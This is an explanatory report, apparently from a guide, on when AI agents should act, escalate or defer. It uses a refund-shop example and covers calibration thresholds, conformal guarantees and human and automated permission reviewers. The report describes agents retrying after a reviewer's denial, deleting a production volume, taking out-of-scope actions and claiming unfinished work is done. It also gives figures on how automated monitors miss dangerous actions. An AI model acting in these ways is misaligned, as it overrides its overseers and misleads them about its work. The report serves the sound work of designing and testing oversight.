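Choosing well among attempts requires only ranking them correctly, so it doesn't show that a run Scout scores at 90% has a 90% chance of being right. The shop would have to check that on its own cases before basing a threshold on the score. The refund agent could draft each refund three times without paying and have a verifier pick one. But if all three drafts refund the customer who wanted a new kettle, they are all wrong, and only low scores for all three would stop the payment.

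## Setting the threshold for acting, asking or handing over

The shop can only use a confidence score once it has decided which scores are too low for the agent to issue a refund on its own. The cutoff depends on the cost of a wrong refund and the cost of having a person check.

### Comparing the two costs

Let *p* be the chance that a proposed refund is right. If the agent pays without review, the shop loses $80 with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × $80. If the agent escalates, the shop pays $4 for a review. Assume for now that the reviewer gets every case right. Escalating is then cheaper when

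4 < (1 − p) × 80, which means p < 1 − 4/80 = 0.95

At p = 0.90, paying without review costs $8 on average, so a $4 review is worth it. At p = 0.98, paying without review costs only $1.60 on average, so the review isn't worth it. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the review cost to the error cost, so a shop with $40 reviews and $800 errors would use the same threshold.

Lin and colleagues note that Chow worked out a version of this rule for classifiers in 1970. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that 1 − (review cost / error cost) is the only threshold that minimises expected cost, provided the agent's estimate of *p* is calibrated. If the agent overstates *p* by four percentage points, a threshold of 0.95 works like one of 0.91, and the shop pays refunds it should have reviewed.

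### When the reviewer misses errors

Now suppose the reviewer catches only a share *k* of the wrong refunds, but never spoils a correct one. Escalating costs $4 plus the errors that slip through, (1 − p)(1 − k) × $80. It beats paying without review when

p < 1 − 4/(80k)

The threshold is about 0.93 when k = 0.7 and about 0.63 when k = 0.136. It reaches zero at k = 0.05, so no review is worthwhile.

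The shop should use less review when its reviewers are worse, because each review costs $4 however much harm it prevents. Paying a refund that has an 80% chance of being right costs $16 on average without review. A perfect reviewer reduces that to the $4 fee, but a reviewer with k = 0.136 raises the total to $17.82. The lower threshold avoids spending money on ineffective reviews but doesn't make the agent any safer, so a shop in that position should improve the reviews or find another safeguard.

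Reviewers also reject some correct refunds. If they reject a share *s* of them, and each of these mistakes also costs $80, the threshold becomes (k − 0.05)/(k + s). With k = 0.7, raising *s* from 0 to 0.02 lowers the threshold from 0.93 to 0.90. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) instead assumes a reviewer who decides afresh and is right with probability *q*, whatever the agent proposed. The threshold just before the final action is then q − 4/80, or 0.85 when *q* is 0.9. It is slightly higher earlier in a run, because escalating also saves the cost of the agent's remaining steps.

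*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows that human review improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the cases the model escalates. The paper tests this with a classifier that predicts when the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. To break even, a reviewer had to be right on about 93% of the escalated cases, which would be hard for a tired employee to achieve.

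The catch rate can also depend on the threshold, since a higher threshold sends people more cases. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who judges 25 actions perfectly and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. The test used 125 actions by coding agents, most of them hard to judge. When the software escalated every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. The lowest share that got through was 42%, when the software escalated 64% of the actions. The simulation assumes how attention declines, so it can't show the best escalation rate for real people. Still, the shop should measure *k* at the number of reviews its threshold produces.

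### Leaving the decision to the model

The shop could put the costs in the prompt and let the agent decide when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how well language models do this, using recorded human decisions from four areas. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would keep a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher. (A fifth set, about dilemmas for self-driving cars, served as a check. Models escalated at least two thirds of those cases.)

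The researchers tested eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. Each model made a prediction, then saw it again and chose to implement it or escalate. Most prompts included an accuracy signal, such as a statement that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. By varying the signal, the researchers could find what they call a model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half the time.

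The implicit thresholds varied widely, and model size didn't predict them. The threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, 81% for the largest Qwen3.5 model, 85% for Mistral Small, 91% for GPT-5-nano and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the estimate was above 100% because they escalated most cases even when the signal was strong.

These prompts didn't mention costs, so none of the thresholds was wrong in itself. But if a shop switched from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini, its agent might start paying refunds it used to escalate, even though the instructions hadn't changed.

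To find the models' estimates of their own accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the signal and compared the new escalation rates with the old curves. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Some errors cancelled out in the averages. GPT-5-mini's estimate of its accuracy averaged 80%, close to the true 78%, but in single conditions it was as much as 38 points too low on loans and 27 points too high on toxic comments.

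The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which puts the best threshold at 75%. This table has the share of cases in which each model made the cheaper choice:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

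Stating the costs barely helped Qwen unless it could also reason at length. The runs with more reasoning covered only 50 cases per condition instead of 250, so the exact gains are uncertain.

Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to read the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and escalate if the result is above 1. The model then chose correctly in nearly every test, with cost ratios from 2 to 50, and did just as well on the film data, which it hadn't seen in training. Without the signal, it chose correctly in about 84% of tests, and in only 48% to 68% at a cost ratio of 4. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

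So the model had learned a calculation that ordinary software can do in one line, but it still lacked a reliable value for *p*. Today's best models are stronger and probably follow stated costs more closely, but they need that value too. The shop should leave the comparison between score and threshold to the harness, and work on making the score more reliable.

### Choosing a threshold from past cases

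The figure of 0.95 applies to the true chance of being right. An agent's score may run higher or lower, so the shop needs to find out which score corresponds to it. Suppose staff check 200 past refunds and find 23 wrong ones. For each possible threshold, they can work out the coverage, which is the share of refunds the agent would have paid without review, and the risk, which is the share of those that were wrong. With invented scores, the result might look like this:

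| Threshold | Paid without review | Coverage | Wrong | Risk | Reviews plus errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 100% | 23 | 11.5% | $1,840 |
| 0.90 | 190 | 95% | 16 | 8.4% | $1,320 |
| 0.95 | 170 | 85% | 9 | 5.3% | $840 |
| 0.97 | 140 | 70% | 4 | 2.9% | $560 |
| 0.99 | 90 | 45% | 2 | 2.2% | $600 |
| Review everything | 0 | 0% | 0 | – | $800 |

The last column assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. The cheapest threshold is 0.97, because this agent is overconfident. Reviewing the 30 refunds that scored between 0.95 and 0.97 costs $120 and saves $400, because five of them were wrong. Reviewing the 50 that scored between 0.97 and 0.99 would cost $200 and save only $160, because two were wrong.

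The cost rule tolerates a 5% chance of error on each refund, whereas the risk column shows the average for all refunds above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.95 that average is 5.3%, but it includes many very safe refunds, which offset a group just above the threshold whose chance of error is too high. A manager who compared the 5.3% with the rule's 5% might wrongly conclude that the threshold is about right.

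If the reviewers catch only 13.6% of errors, the cheapest threshold in the table becomes 0.90, at a total cost of about $1,804. That is only slightly less than the $1,840 cost with no review.

The cost column is also better than AUROC, the ranking measure, for comparing two scoring methods. In the river study, Yu and colleagues trained a model to predict errors from six kinds of warning sign. Its AUROC was slightly higher than that of the classifier's plain confidence (0.889 against 0.869), but decisions based on it had a higher daily cost (0.567 against 0.416, where one review is 1). A missed warm day counted as much as 100 reviews, so the model had to recognise error risks of about 1%, and it had only 1,195 examples to learn from. It sent 44% of days to review, compared with 31% for plain confidence.

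### What a finite-sample guarantee promises

With only 200 cases, the choice between 0.97 and 0.99 depends on two errors. Conformal methods account for this by turning a labelled sample into a guarantee without assuming any particular distribution of scores. The simplest version, conformal risk control, picks the lowest threshold at which

(wrong cases acted on + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where *n* is the number of labelled cases and α is the highest error rate the shop will accept. The extra 1 allows for the next case being wrong. In an example from *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), 300 labelled problems and a limit of 6.5% allow at most 18 wrong answers, since 19/301 is 6.31%. For the shop's 200 refunds and a limit of 5%, the method would choose 0.95 from the table, since 10/201 is 4.98%. That threshold meets the limit but costs $280 more than 0.97. The guarantee caps errors and takes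 no account of the cost of reviews.

The 5% is also a share of all refund cases, including the escalated ones. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to decide which taps and swipes a phone agent may carry out. The paper describes a 1% limit as keeping harmful actions to 1% of autonomous actions, but its formula limits them to 1% of all proposed actions. If the agent carried out half of its proposals, up to 2% of the actions it carried out could be harmful.

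Conformal risk control also guarantees the limit only on average over all the samples the shop might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can lead to a threshold that breaks it. Learn-then-Test gives a stronger guarantee, that the threshold it approves meets the limit with a stated probability, such as 95%. It assumes each candidate threshold is too risky until the data show otherwise.

Suppose the shop wants at most 7% of the refunds paid without review to be wrong. At a threshold of 0.97, four of 140 were wrong. If the shop had chosen 0.97 before seeing the results, an exact binomial calculation would put the true error rate at no more than 6.4%, with 95% confidence. If it picks the best of five candidates after seeing the results, there is a greater chance that the one it picks passed by luck. The usual correction divides the permitted 5% chance of a mistake among the five, which raises the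 bound to 8.1%, so 0.97 fails. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a method that needs no correction, in which the order of testing is fixed in advance and testing stops at the first failure. If the shop starts from 0.99, both 0.99 and 0.97 pass, and 0.95 fails.

Certifying a strict error limit takes a lot of labelled data. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Each certificate used 200 labelled questions and the model's stated confidence. At a limit of 20% wrong answers, only three of the 22 combinations of model and test earned a certificate, and at 10% none did. Even Qwen2.5-14B failed at 10% on a science test where it got 92% of the answers right. These models are small, but having only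 200 questions would make a strict limit hard to certify for a better model too. To certify a 5% limit at a threshold chosen beforehand, the shop needs at least 59 labelled refunds above the threshold with no errors, or 181 with four.

Shen also applied thresholds set on the science test to the other test, which asks about common misconceptions. With raw scores, all five models exceeded the 20% limit, by 1 to 31 percentage points. A threshold chosen for headphone refunds may be just as unreliable when applied to missing parcels.

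### How an agent's history strains the assumptions

These guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning the labelled cases and the new one could have arrived in any order without changing the statistics. Separate refund requests may come close to meeting this assumption, but the steps within one run don't, because each depends on what the agent did before.

*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) therefore treats the whole run as one case. The steps can then depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are exchangeable. This also avoids adding up separate guarantees for each step. As Lin and colleagues point out, if each of *T* steps has a guaranteed error rate of at most α, the whole run is only guaranteed an error rate of at most T × α, so six steps at 1% each give a bound of 6%.

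The score also has to cover the whole run. Opoku and Banahene built a question-answering test in which retrieval got worse after calibration. When they calibrated only a score for the final answer, the system accepted a faulty run 31.7% of the time, against a limit of 8%. With a score that included retrieval, this fell to almost zero, though the system had to intervene in 68% of runs instead of 45%. The retrieval failures were simulated, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about real agents, but no score that ignores retrieval can reflect a bad search.

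A new policy, model or payment tool breaks exchangeability between runs. Opoku and Banahene add an allowance for such drift but acknowledge that no method can certify the old error rate without assuming some link between old and new data. In one of their tests, the median allowance was 67.5 percentage points, although the actual error rate was 0.3%. An allowance that large is useless as a guarantee, and they present it as a warning that the old data no longer fit.

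Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, instead keep a running test for each candidate threshold and use only those that the results so far support. Their guarantee holds at every point in the stream, even if the model changes. But the method requires feedback on which actions were right, and the shop may not hear about a wrong refund for weeks.

The threshold can also change the histories. If the agent hands one step to someone else, everything after that step may differ from the runs the shop used for calibration.

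### Deferring to a larger model

Some systems escalate to a stronger model. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) pairs a small, cheap model with a large, expensive one. The small model reasons about the next step and proposes an action. The software then calculates an uncertainty score from the action's token probabilities. If the score is above the threshold, the large model reasons from scratch and its action replaces the small model's.

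To set the threshold, the researchers recorded 100 runs by the small model alone and chose the score that would have triggered about five large-model calls per run. They then tested 400 simulated household tasks in ALFWorld, with these results for Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one:

| Who acts | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68.3% | $9.22 |
| Large model at random steps | 77.0% | $14.15 |
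| Large model at uncertain steps | 80.8% | $16.25 |
| Large model alone | 78.3% | $45.21 |

The pair did as well as the large model alone, at roughly a third of the cost, when it deferred about 15% of the steps to the large model. But calling the large model at random steps provided most of the improvement. Using the score to choose the steps added about four percentage points, not much more than the uncertainty in the results. In MiniGrid, a simple maze game, the pair solved 95% of the tasks and GPT-5.2 alone solved 99%.

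Deferral shifts the later scores because the small model continues from a history that contains the large model's actions. A good action may lead to an easier situation, or the unfamiliar steps may be harder for the small model to continue from. As a result, a threshold that triggered five calls per run in the recordings can trigger more or fewer in use. Piatrashyn and colleagues found only a slight difference, and suggest calibrating with deferral switched on.

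They also found that most deferrals in ALFWorld came late, after the small model had already run into difficulty. Whether that matters depends on the task. In *The Handoff Tax* (2026), late handovers to a stronger model saved the most money and usually did no harm, except when the weaker model had already produced part of the final result. On a task that involved writing text from data, the score was 49.3 with an early handover and 45.6 with a late one. A wrong order number that the refund agent picked at step two could cause the same problem for a stronger model that takes over later.

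Two certified versions followed in 2026. Shen's method, published in August, certifies single answers. Farzaneh and Simeone's method, published in July in *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (2026), certifies whole runs. They run complete tasks under every candidate setting, so the data include any changes that deferral causes. They then use Learn-then-Test to select settings that, with 90% confidence, keep average success above a floor and the share of deferred steps below a limit.

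The system also stops the small model's reasoning once its choice has settled. This reduced reasoning by 43% to 65% compared with deferral alone, and there is some evidence that it improved the scores. With unlimited reasoning, the small model tended to reason its way into bad actions and then deferred less often.

The certified success floor was only 22% for questions that required several searches and 52% for household tasks, and the limit allowed the agent to defer up to 70% of its steps. The guarantee also assumes that new tasks come from the same source as the calibration tasks. If no setting passes, the system lets the small model work alone. This avoids deferrals but removes the floor on success, so the refund shop would need to send every case to a person instead.

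### Different thresholds for different actions

The threshold should rise with the size of the refund. If a wrong refund costs the shop its full amount and a review costs $4, the threshold is 0.80 for a $20 refund, 0.95 for $80 and 0.995 for $800. No score discussed so far can reliably distinguish a 99.5% chance of being right from a 98% chance, so the shop should review every refund above a certain amount.

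The right threshold also depends on the direction of the error. The river study weighted a missed warm day 100 times as heavily as a review, and a false alarm three times as heavily. With perfect reviewers, Yu and colleagues would therefore review a "safe" prediction if its risk of error is above 1%, but a "too warm" prediction only if the risk is above 33%. The refund agent can use one threshold for paying and another for refusing, since a wrong payment and an unfair refusal rarely do equal harm.

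An error also costs less if it can be undone. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) rates tools for reading and searching as low risk, those for reversible changes such as saving a draft as medium risk, and those for deleting data, sending emails or transferring money as high risk. *POLAR* (2026) draws finer distinctions between actions that have an exact inverse, actions that can be undone only while a certain condition holds, and actions that can be made good only at a loss. If the shop holds each refund for an hour and staff cancel half of the wrong ones in that time, the expected cost of a wrong refund falls from $80 to $40, and the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.90.

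A check limited to irreversible actions can prevent much of the harm even when the agent's judgement is poor. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that damage correct work after a user wrongly accuses them of a mistake. In one version, the harness blocked rollbacks and deletions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time. Harmful over-correction fell from 41.9% to 11.9%, although the agents still often admitted to mistakes they hadn't made.

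The shop can also remove a tool before the run starts. If the agent can't pay more than $500, a bad confidence score can't cause a mistaken $800 payment.

### Asking, searching, handing over or stopping

If the score is below the threshold, the agent shouldn't pay yet, but human review is only one alternative. Lin and colleagues point out that two runs can be equally likely to fail even though a quick question would save one and nothing would save the other. It is better to compare how much each option would improve the outcome and how much effort it would take.

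Suppose a customer writes, "My lamp arrived broken. Please sort this out." The agent estimates a 60% chance that she wants a refund and a 40% chance that she wants a new lamp. If a wrong action costs $80, refunding her immediately would cost $32 on average. Asking her might cost $0.50 in time and delay, and if her answer raises the agent's confidence to 98%, the average total cost falls to $2.10. Handing the message to a reviewer would cost $4, and the reviewer would still have to guess or ask her.

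The agent should ask the question that is likely to remove the most doubt about what the customer wants. Lin and colleagues give this as a formula, in which the best question *q* has the highest value of

I(θ; A_q | h_t)

Here θ is the customer's intention, A_q is her possible answer and h_t is the history so far. The expression is the expected drop in entropy, the measure of disagreement used earlier for repeated answers. With a 60/40 split, the entropy is 0.67. Asking "Would you like a refund or a replacement?" should reduce it to almost zero, while asking for the colour of the lamp would leave it unchanged.

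Searching is better than asking the customer when the missing fact is in the shop's own systems. She can't be expected to know which version of clause 4.2 applies to her order. If the missing fact is her preference, the agent has to ask her, because no policy document contains it. So the harness needs information on what the agent is unsure about, as well as how unsure it is.

Handing a case to a person makes sense when that person knows more than the agent or can authorize an exception. The cases with the lowest scores aren't always the best ones to send. If a blurred photo is the only evidence of damage, the reviewer may do no better than the agent, and the $4 would be better spent on a case an experienced employee could settle at once.

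Sometimes the agent should just stop, for example if the order has already been refunded or the customer has withdrawn her request. In *CORA*, Feng and colleagues use a second model to review each action that scored as too risky. It recommends asking the user to confirm, having the agent reconsider, or aborting.

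## Placing human checkpoints where people will catch errors

When the harness sends refunds to a person for approval, the shop benefits only if that person stops the wrong ones. A reviewer's catch rate is the share of wrong actions she stops. It depends on what she sees and how many requests she has already answered. The checkpoint also has to come before the money is sent, or even a perfect reviewer can't prevent the error.

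### Where a person can step in

A person can approve the agent's plan before work starts, which suits large, uniform jobs. If the shop recalls a faulty kettle and wants to refund 300 buyers, a manager can check the list of orders and the total once instead of answering 300 requests. But the agent may not keep to the plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. The harness can enforce the plan by blocking any payment that isn't on the approved list.

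Requiring approval for every action lets a person review each change before it happens, but it produces the most requests. Requiring approval only for risky actions produces far fewer, but each action must then be classified as risky or routine, and a bad refund classified as routine goes through without review.

A person can also watch the agent work and interrupt when something looks wrong. This works for a coding agent that spends twenty minutes on changes the user can undo, but it's a poor fit for payments, which take about a second. The PocketOS agent deleted the production volume with a single request.

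Reviewing the finished result takes the least effort, but it comes too late for anything irreversible. The reviewer also has to check the result itself, not the agent's description of it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can keep working until a second model judges that it has met a stated goal. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), this second model can't run commands or read files, so it judges only what appears in the conversation. "All tests pass" works as a goal because the test output appears there, but the agent could satisfy "finish the project" just by claiming it had finished.

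Few experiments compare these options. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises two. In one, 48 participants preferred confirming steps in the middle of a task to confirming everything at the end, but this doesn't show whether they caught more errors that way. In the other, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote rules in advance. The written rules blocked the fewest actions that went too far. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", which only sent the decisions back to them later, and a person explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

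### What the reviewer has to see

A reviewer needs to see the effect of an action, as the study of file damage found with commands. For the mistyped order number, the preview described earlier would show her that the money is going to another customer's card for a desk lamp. The approval request should also state that the customer who wrote in asked about a kettle. It should state whether the shop can still cancel the payment, and until when. The harness, not the agent, should write all of this.

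A permission request should put the important line at the top, since many people read only part of the request. In a survey of 107 software practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. Some look mainly at one element, such as the named file (32%) or the command or title (25%).

Some evidence suggests that showing people the concrete change helps. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven types without scrutiny, including destructive commands and access to secrets. However, careful developers may both inspect diffs and scrutinize actions more, so the diffs themselves may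 not explain the difference.

The order in which reviewers see information probably matters too. Mitchell and colleagues note that people agree with an AI system's decision more readily when they see it before forming their own. For large refunds, the shop could first show the reviewer the customer's message and the order, have them choose between a refund, a replacement and a refusal, and then show what the agent proposed. This takes longer, so it isn't worth it for a $20 refund.

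The reviewer also needs a way to show how much she is rejecting, so Salerno and colleagues recommend separating "not this action" from "not this approach". Without that distinction, an agent whose $60 refund has just been rejected may try $55. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which an automated reviewer had just denied an agent's request. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% to 7% of runs, depending on the version of the test, mostly by retrying something similar, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The shop can have the harness lock payments on an order once a reviewer has ruled them out, so that it doesn't have to rely on the model to stop trying.

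### The study of 1,053 testers

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making automatic review the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. A second model now reviews risky actions that users previously had to approve by hand. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the company's reasons and includes a large experiment on human reviewers.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

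Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the command. The automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session stopped it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat throughout the session.

In 800 cases the automated reviewer blocked a command that the tester approved, and in six cases the tester blocked one that the reviewer approved. The reviewer missed 116 commands in total, so the testers caught about 5% of its misses. If their errors had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Adding a human check after the automated reviewer would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

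Under the threshold formula, none of the refund shop's decisions are worth reviewing if reviewers catch 5% of errors or fewer, because a $4 review then prevents at most $4 of expected loss.

Anthropic also reports that, in ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off entirely. The company attributes this behavior to approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with repeated requests.

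### How far to trust the result

Anthropic sells the product and published the study to justify a change it was making. That is a reason to check what the study leaves out, though not enough to dismiss its numbers. The article gives no false alarm rate for the experiment. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so 89% means little unless we know how many harmless commands the software would also have blocked.

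The testers also had nothing of their own at risk. Developers protecting their own databases will presumably look harder, at least some of the time, so 13.6% may be too low for them. Anthropic has some data on real users, from sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. A model graded each session for harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatically reviewed ones. These users did have a stake in the outcome, but they chose which mode to use, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work.

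The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence of careless review than it looks, because most requests are harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. Only a planted dangerous command can distinguish a reviewer who reads and agrees from one who just clicks. The 39% figure for plans, in turn, is weaker evidence of careful review than it looks, since people often reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they found a mistake. It does suggest that users engage more when asked about what they want.

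The fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts. They may have been the ones who clicked fastest, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor placed the dangerous command at random. More than four in five testers approved the command even early on, so fatigue can't be the main problem.

None of this nearly closes the gap between 13.6% and 89%, at least for plainly dangerous commands. A wrong refund is harder to recognise because it looks just like a right one, but the shop's reviewers do this work for a living. The shop should base its calculations on its own measurements rather than on either figure.

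### An automated reviewer as two thresholds

The automated reviewer works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision with a low threshold, and flags any action that doesn't look clearly harmless. The second reasons at length about the flagged actions and applies a higher threshold, blocking only those that still look wrong.

Suppose the first stage misses a share m₁ of the dangerous actions and flags a share f₁ of the harmless ones. The second stage then releases a share m₂ of the dangerous actions it receives and keeps blocking a share f₂ of the harmless ones. Overall,

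dangerous actions missed = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

harmless actions blocked = f₁ × f₂

Anthropic measured the first version on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The first stage flagged 8.5% of the harmless calls and the full system blocked 0.4%, so the second stage cleared about 95% of the false alarms. On the 52 real overeager actions described earlier, the first stage missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%, so the second stage released about one in nine of the overeager actions it reviewed. With 52 cases, the full system's true miss rate could be roughly 9% to 30%.

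The arrangement adds little overhead because the slow, careful stage handles only a small share of the actions. Many actions skip both stages. In the version Anthropic described, these included reading files and editing files inside the user's project. A false alarm usually leads to just one retry, because the agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the harness escalates to a person.

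Anthropic concedes this may be a step backward for someone who actually checks every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

### The stress test of 128 ambiguous tasks

This kind of reviewer looked much worse in an independent test. Ji and colleagues tested one coding agent's automatic mode on AmPermBench, a benchmark they built from 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. Many of the instructions don't specify the exact target. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope were approved, and that many actions that changed something never reached the reviewer.

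In November, Yang and colleagues published results for the same 128 tasks on three products:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The researchers could not show that any of the three reviewers blocked bad actions more often than good ones. The samples were small, and the reviewers' decisions varied between runs. When the researchers gave Claude Code's reviewer the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times, it missed 13, then 10, then 16. Each reviewer also judged its own agent's actions, so the table can't be used to rank the products.

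This test is arguably unfair, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. Under the benchmark's answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the user never mentions ownership. A human reviewer with the same information might well have approved the deletion, so the test may be measuring how well the agent guesses unstated rules.

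However, Anthropic instructs its reviewer to treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. By that standard, the reviewer should have blocked the agent from deleting files on a vague request. This argument seems the stronger one for irreversible actions, because a reviewer that can't tell whose files they are can always have the agent ask the user.

Yang and colleagues reduced both kinds of error by adding one statement of scope to each request, for example that the agent may delete only a certain user's files in a certain environment. On the same recorded actions, the miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the share of permitted actions blocked fell from 10–42% to 2–3%. These results are close to the best possible, because the statements spell out the rules behind the answer key. When the agents ran the tasks again with the statements included,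 they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

Stronger reviewing models didn't help. Codex's reviewer missed 77 of 84 cases with its usual model and 82 with a more capable one. Claude Opus 5.5 refused every second-stage request in Claude Code, which counts a refusal as a block. That is why it missed only one case in 24, a far lower rate than Claude Code's usual model.

The refund shop can state the agent's scope in one sentence: the agent may refund only items that the customer has asked to return for a refund, from orders in her own account. Both the agent and any automated reviewer should receive this statement. The reviewer would then have grounds to stop a refund to a customer who wanted a new kettle instead, or who only asked where her parcel was.

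### How people supervise agents in practice

As people get used to an agent, they require approvals less often and interrupt it more often. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. New users interrupted it in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%.

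Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to active monitoring. That may be right, but an interruption doesn't necessarily mean the user caught an error. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The figures also predate the new default, so many of these users had to switch approvals off themselves.

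The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13% and to get approval in 11%. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

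In a separate sample of almost a million tool calls by other companies' agents, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. A checkpoint on irreversible actions alone would therefore interrupt most agents very rarely. It would interrupt the refund agent much more often, since that agent moves money in nearly every run.

The developer surveys suggest that people who are careful in one place aren't necessarily careful in another. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be chance. Of the developers aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Heavy users probably hear of more incidents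 and also approve more, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. So a training session about well-known incidents probably wouldn't help the shop much.

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, a third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at unexpected requests. One of the 18 people the researchers interviewed complained that reading every request defeats the purpose of working faster. Both surveys rely on volunteers' accounts of their own behavior, and people tend to overstate how careful they are, so respondents are probably less careful than they say.

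In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted an agent to pause for changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause for ambiguous instructions. How much freedom they gave an agent depended far more on the individual developer than on the kind of work. This is a reason for a shop with several reviewers to build the pauses into the harness rather than leave them to each employee's settings.

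### Agents trained to ask first

An agent can also decide for itself when to ask a person for approval. OpenAI gives its models a confirmation policy, which lists the actions that need the user's approval first, such as making a purchase. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that developers can supply their own policy.

The September card for GPT-6 Astra shows how much the policy helps. OpenAI tested its models on workplace tasks designed to cause trouble, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and measured how often something unwanted happened:

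| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

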